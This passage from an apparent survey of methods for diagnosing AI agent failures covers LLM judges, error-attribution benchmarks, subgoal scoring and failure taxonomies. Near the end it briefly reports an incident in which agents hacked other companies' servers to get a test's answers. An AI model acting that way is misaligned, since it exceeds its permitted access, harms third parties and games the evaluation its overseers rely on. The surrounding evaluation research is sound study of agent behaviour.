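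Such changes usually improve the definitions but leave earlier labels out of date. A developer who doesn't relabel the earlier runs could mistake a change in the definition for a change in the agent. The team also needs to do a final test of agreement on new runs, since it wrote the definitions to fit the runs it had already discussed.

### Finding errors and naming them

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could find and classify every error in a run. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors in 148 runs of web research and software repair. For each error, they recorded the step, category and evidence, and rated its impact low, medium or high.

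Judges from early 2025 did badly. These are three of the eight results on the web-research runs:

| Judge | Category F1 | Right step | Right step and category | Correlation with people's overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 55% | 18% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 0.30 | 54% | 9% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 20% | 5% | 0.74 |

Claude was the worst of the three at finding and naming errors but the best at scoring whole runs, so a judge that scores reliably may not diagnose failures well. On the longer software runs, Gemini got both the step and the category right only 5% of the time, and the runs were too long for three of the eight judges to take as input.

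A judge can score fairly well on these measures while missing rare but serious failures. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines the two step-based figures as shares of the errors that the judge reports, so missed errors don't lower them. The category F1 gives more weight to common categories, and two of these, formatting errors and ignored instructions, make up 42% of all errors.

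The human labels are also less certain than they could be. Reviewers changed the labels on about 5% of the steps they checked, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But reviewers who start from someone else's labels may accept some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Newer methods do better. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) introduces Sauron, a judge that investigates a run over several sessions instead of reading it in one or two calls. Using GPT-5.6 Sol on the web-research runs, Sauron identified the right step more often than the better of two simpler methods, by 18 percentage points, and identified both the right step and category more often by 19 points. The simpler methods used the same model, so the gain came from how the judge searched the run. Sauron cost two to three times as much, but with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra it still beat both at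 about half their cost.

### Naming the step that caused the failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked for just one error per run. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The judge must name the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If $Z(\tau)$ is 1 when run $\tau$ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected, the decisive step is

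$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them before they discussed those cases. The best judging methods with GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the test with newer models. Their own method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps backwards to their sources and forwards to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent left out a film at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly blamed step 16. These are the results with GLM-5.2, the model that did best with DeFA:

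| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Read one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA's exact-step accuracy was almost three times that of a judge that read the whole run at once, but its lead shrank to ten points when answers could be off by one step and to three points when they could be off by three. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway would gain much less from DeFA than the exact-step figures suggest. The three-step standard is easy to meet, though, because many of these runs have ten steps or fewer.

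Deng and colleagues also used 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with known errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of these runs but named the right category in only 41.0%. Reading the whole run at once gave 69.7% and 28.0%. Inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, so the step figures may overstate accuracy on ordinary failures. Still, a judge that finds an error often misidentifies its category, much as the judges in *Counsel* often flagged the right step for the wrong reason.

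Some failures have no decisive step. If the agent never sends the hotel email, it could have sent it at any point before it stopped. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action after which success became impossible. Only 66 runs had such an action. In the rest, the agent had given up or stopped while success was still possible, so they labeled the point where it gave up.

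This convention makes high scores easy to get. On the data Naagarajan and Streif tested, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule from the judge's accuracy. If a judge is right 80% of the time and always blaming the last step is right 75% of the time, reading the run has added only five points.

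People can agree on the critical step when runs are short. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120.

Judges that are often wrong about single runs can still be useful for counting failures across many runs. For one team of agents built by hand, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures. Such counts are useful only if the judge's mistakes aren't consistently skewed toward one agent or category.

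### Judging progress step by step

A developer can also record how far each run got before it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, with later subgoals depending on earlier ones. In the hotel task, for example, the agent must find the hotels before it can list them and create the spreadsheet before it can send it. For each step, a judge decides which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step makes progress on it or completes it.

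The results separate agents that look nearly equal on completed tasks:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | 75.7% | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| Feasible subgoals completed | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Keyboard steps that made progress | 92.9% | 89.2% | 73.1% |
| Dragging and pointer-moving steps that made progress | 73.9% | 41.0% | 57.3% |

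If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Luna about 27%. Opus 5 therefore tended to fail earlier. Opus 4.7 had particular trouble with dragging, while Luna was weaker at using the keyboard, so models with the same success rate again appear to need different fixes. The step labels also showed wasted steps in successful runs. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took 59 irrelevant steps in a row.

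The subgoal figures are more trustworthy than the figures for types of action. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human annotators on the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for independent human reviewers. It was much worse at deciding whether a step made progress (macro-F1 of 0.75, against 0.94 for people) and whether a subgoal was feasible (0.62 against 0.92).

The judge may also favour its own model family. Wang and colleagues find it reassuring that Sol ranked itself below four Claude models on completed tasks. But the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on completed subgoals.

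### Repairs based on the labels

Failure labels are worth the effort only if they lead to better agents, and two studies tested this. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) studied agents that follow "skills", which are reusable written instructions. A judge identified which instructions the agents had broken in failed tasks. The researchers then emphasised those instructions without adding new ones, and the agents ran each task three more times. On average, this recovered 16.0% of the failed tasks, though some might have succeeded on another attempt anyway.

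When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to an existing system that writes skills from past runs, its accuracy on new tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. The diagnoses included the step and an explanation as well as a category, so the gain doesn't show how useful the categories are on their own.

### More categories, fewer runs in each

Detailed categories make it easier to identify specific repairs, but each contains fewer runs. An agent with 40 failures averages 13 in each of three categories, or about three in each of 14. If four of the 40 fall into one category, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. A drop from four failures to two after a repair would be very weak evidence that the repair worked.

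Exact agreement also falls as the number of categories grows. If two judges choose the same broad group for 80% of failures, and the same subcategory in three-quarters of those cases, they agree exactly on 60% of failures. Tan and colleagues' judge agreed with people in 88.6% of cases on whether a run had tested an instruction. Agreement fell to 81.9% when the label also had to show whether the agent had followed the instruction.

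Some divisions reduce agreement more than others. Splitting "unsuitable hotel" into price, distance and refund terms should be easy because the judge can check each one, but splitting it into "misunderstood the request" and "forgot the request" requires the judge to guess at the agent's reasoning. A developer can keep the detailed labels to find examples worth reading, and use only the broad groups to compare agents.

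### Runs that don't fit one category

TRAIL's runs contain an average of 5.7 errors each, so a single category would hide most of them. Naming one decisive error can also be hard. Suppose the agent lists a non-refundable hotel at step 7 and sends the email to the wrong address at step 12. If a replay corrects only one of these mistakes, the run still fails, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues instead correct the later actions too, which makes step 7 decisive. The developer still has to fix both errors, so the judge should list both even if it marks one as the main cause.

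Suppose the agent lists a $180 hotel at step 3, repairs that error by replacing the hotel at step 5, and then makes the refund mistake at step 7. Zhang and colleagues' rule, read literally, could identify step 3 as the cause of the failure, because correcting that step and everything after it would also produce a success. A replay that changed only step 3 would still fail, which correctly rules out step 3 as the cause. A separate "repaired" label would keep the error on record without counting it as the reason for failure.

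OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as complete if the judge marks it complete at any step. An agent that saved a correct spreadsheet and later overwrote it could therefore still get credit for it. The judge needs to check the final state as well as each step.

An agent can succeed despite using a faulty method. It might list three hotels without checking their terms and happen to choose refundable ones. The list deserves a pass, but the same method will probably fail on another search. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared MAST labels on successful and failed runs and found that poor verification strongly predicted failure. That comparison is impossible if the judge categorises only failed runs.

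An agent should fail if it uses certain methods, even when its result is correct. Wang and colleagues cite an incident reported by OpenAI in which agents hacked other companies' servers to get the answers to a test. Developers need to decide in advance which methods these are.

A list of failure categories made for one kind of agent may not fit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of their failures had no equivalent in the MAST taxonomy, while three MAST categories, including repeated steps, didn't arise because they assume a shared process. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a team of agents that settled on a middle estimate to reach consensus, a failure that matched no single MAST category.

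A judge that must choose from a fixed list will put a failure that fits none of the categories in the nearest one, which makes that problem look more common than it is. An "other" option with a short note avoids this, and if many of the notes are similar, the list needs a new category. "Other" should be separate from "unresolved", because a judge may clearly identify an error that no category covers.

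### Could a category list change the verdict?

A judge given a list of possible errors may look for them and become stricter. Small error rates also add up across the categories, as they do across a long list of criteria. If the judge wrongly reports each of 14 categories 2% of the time, independently, and fails any run with a reported error, it will reject about a quarter of flawless runs. The false-alarm rate for a category can be far higher than 2%, as it was when GPT-4o reported side effects in web-agent runs.

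A list could also make a judge more accurate by reminding it to check the refund terms. But it could make the judge more lenient if the judge passes a run because its error isn't on the list.

None of these studies tests the effect. Who&When contains only failed runs, so its judges have no success verdict to change. Cemri and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples, but they measured agreement on categories. Pisupati and colleagues gave all their judges a list of error types to help them think of possible failures, so their results can't show what the judges would have flagged without it.

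A direct test would use successful and failed runs that experts had labelled without seeing the list. The same judge would read each run several times under four prompts:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | The starting point |
| Verdict only, plus neutral text as long as the list | The effect of a longer prompt |
| List shown, verdict first, then a category | The effect of seeing the list |
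| List shown, category or "no error" first, then the verdict | The added effect of choosing a category first |

The researchers should compare false passes and false failures separately. If the list of categories makes the judge fail more good runs as well as more bad ones, it may only have raised the standard for passing. If false passes drop and false failures stay the same, the list has improved the judge's verdicts. The researchers could also remove the category that matches each run's real error, to see whether the judge then misses that error.

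The test would need a few hundred runs of each kind. Suppose the list changes a share $b$ of the verdicts on good runs from pass to fail and a share $c$ from fail to pass. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of good runs is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

If $b$ is 8% and $c$ is 3%, the test needs about 340 good runs.

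Until someone runs such a test, a developer can avoid the problem by using two calls. The first returns a verdict, and its prompt doesn't mention the categories. The second has the list in its prompt and returns a category, but can't change the verdict. The developer can also use the second call on a sample of passed runs to see which errors occur in successful work.
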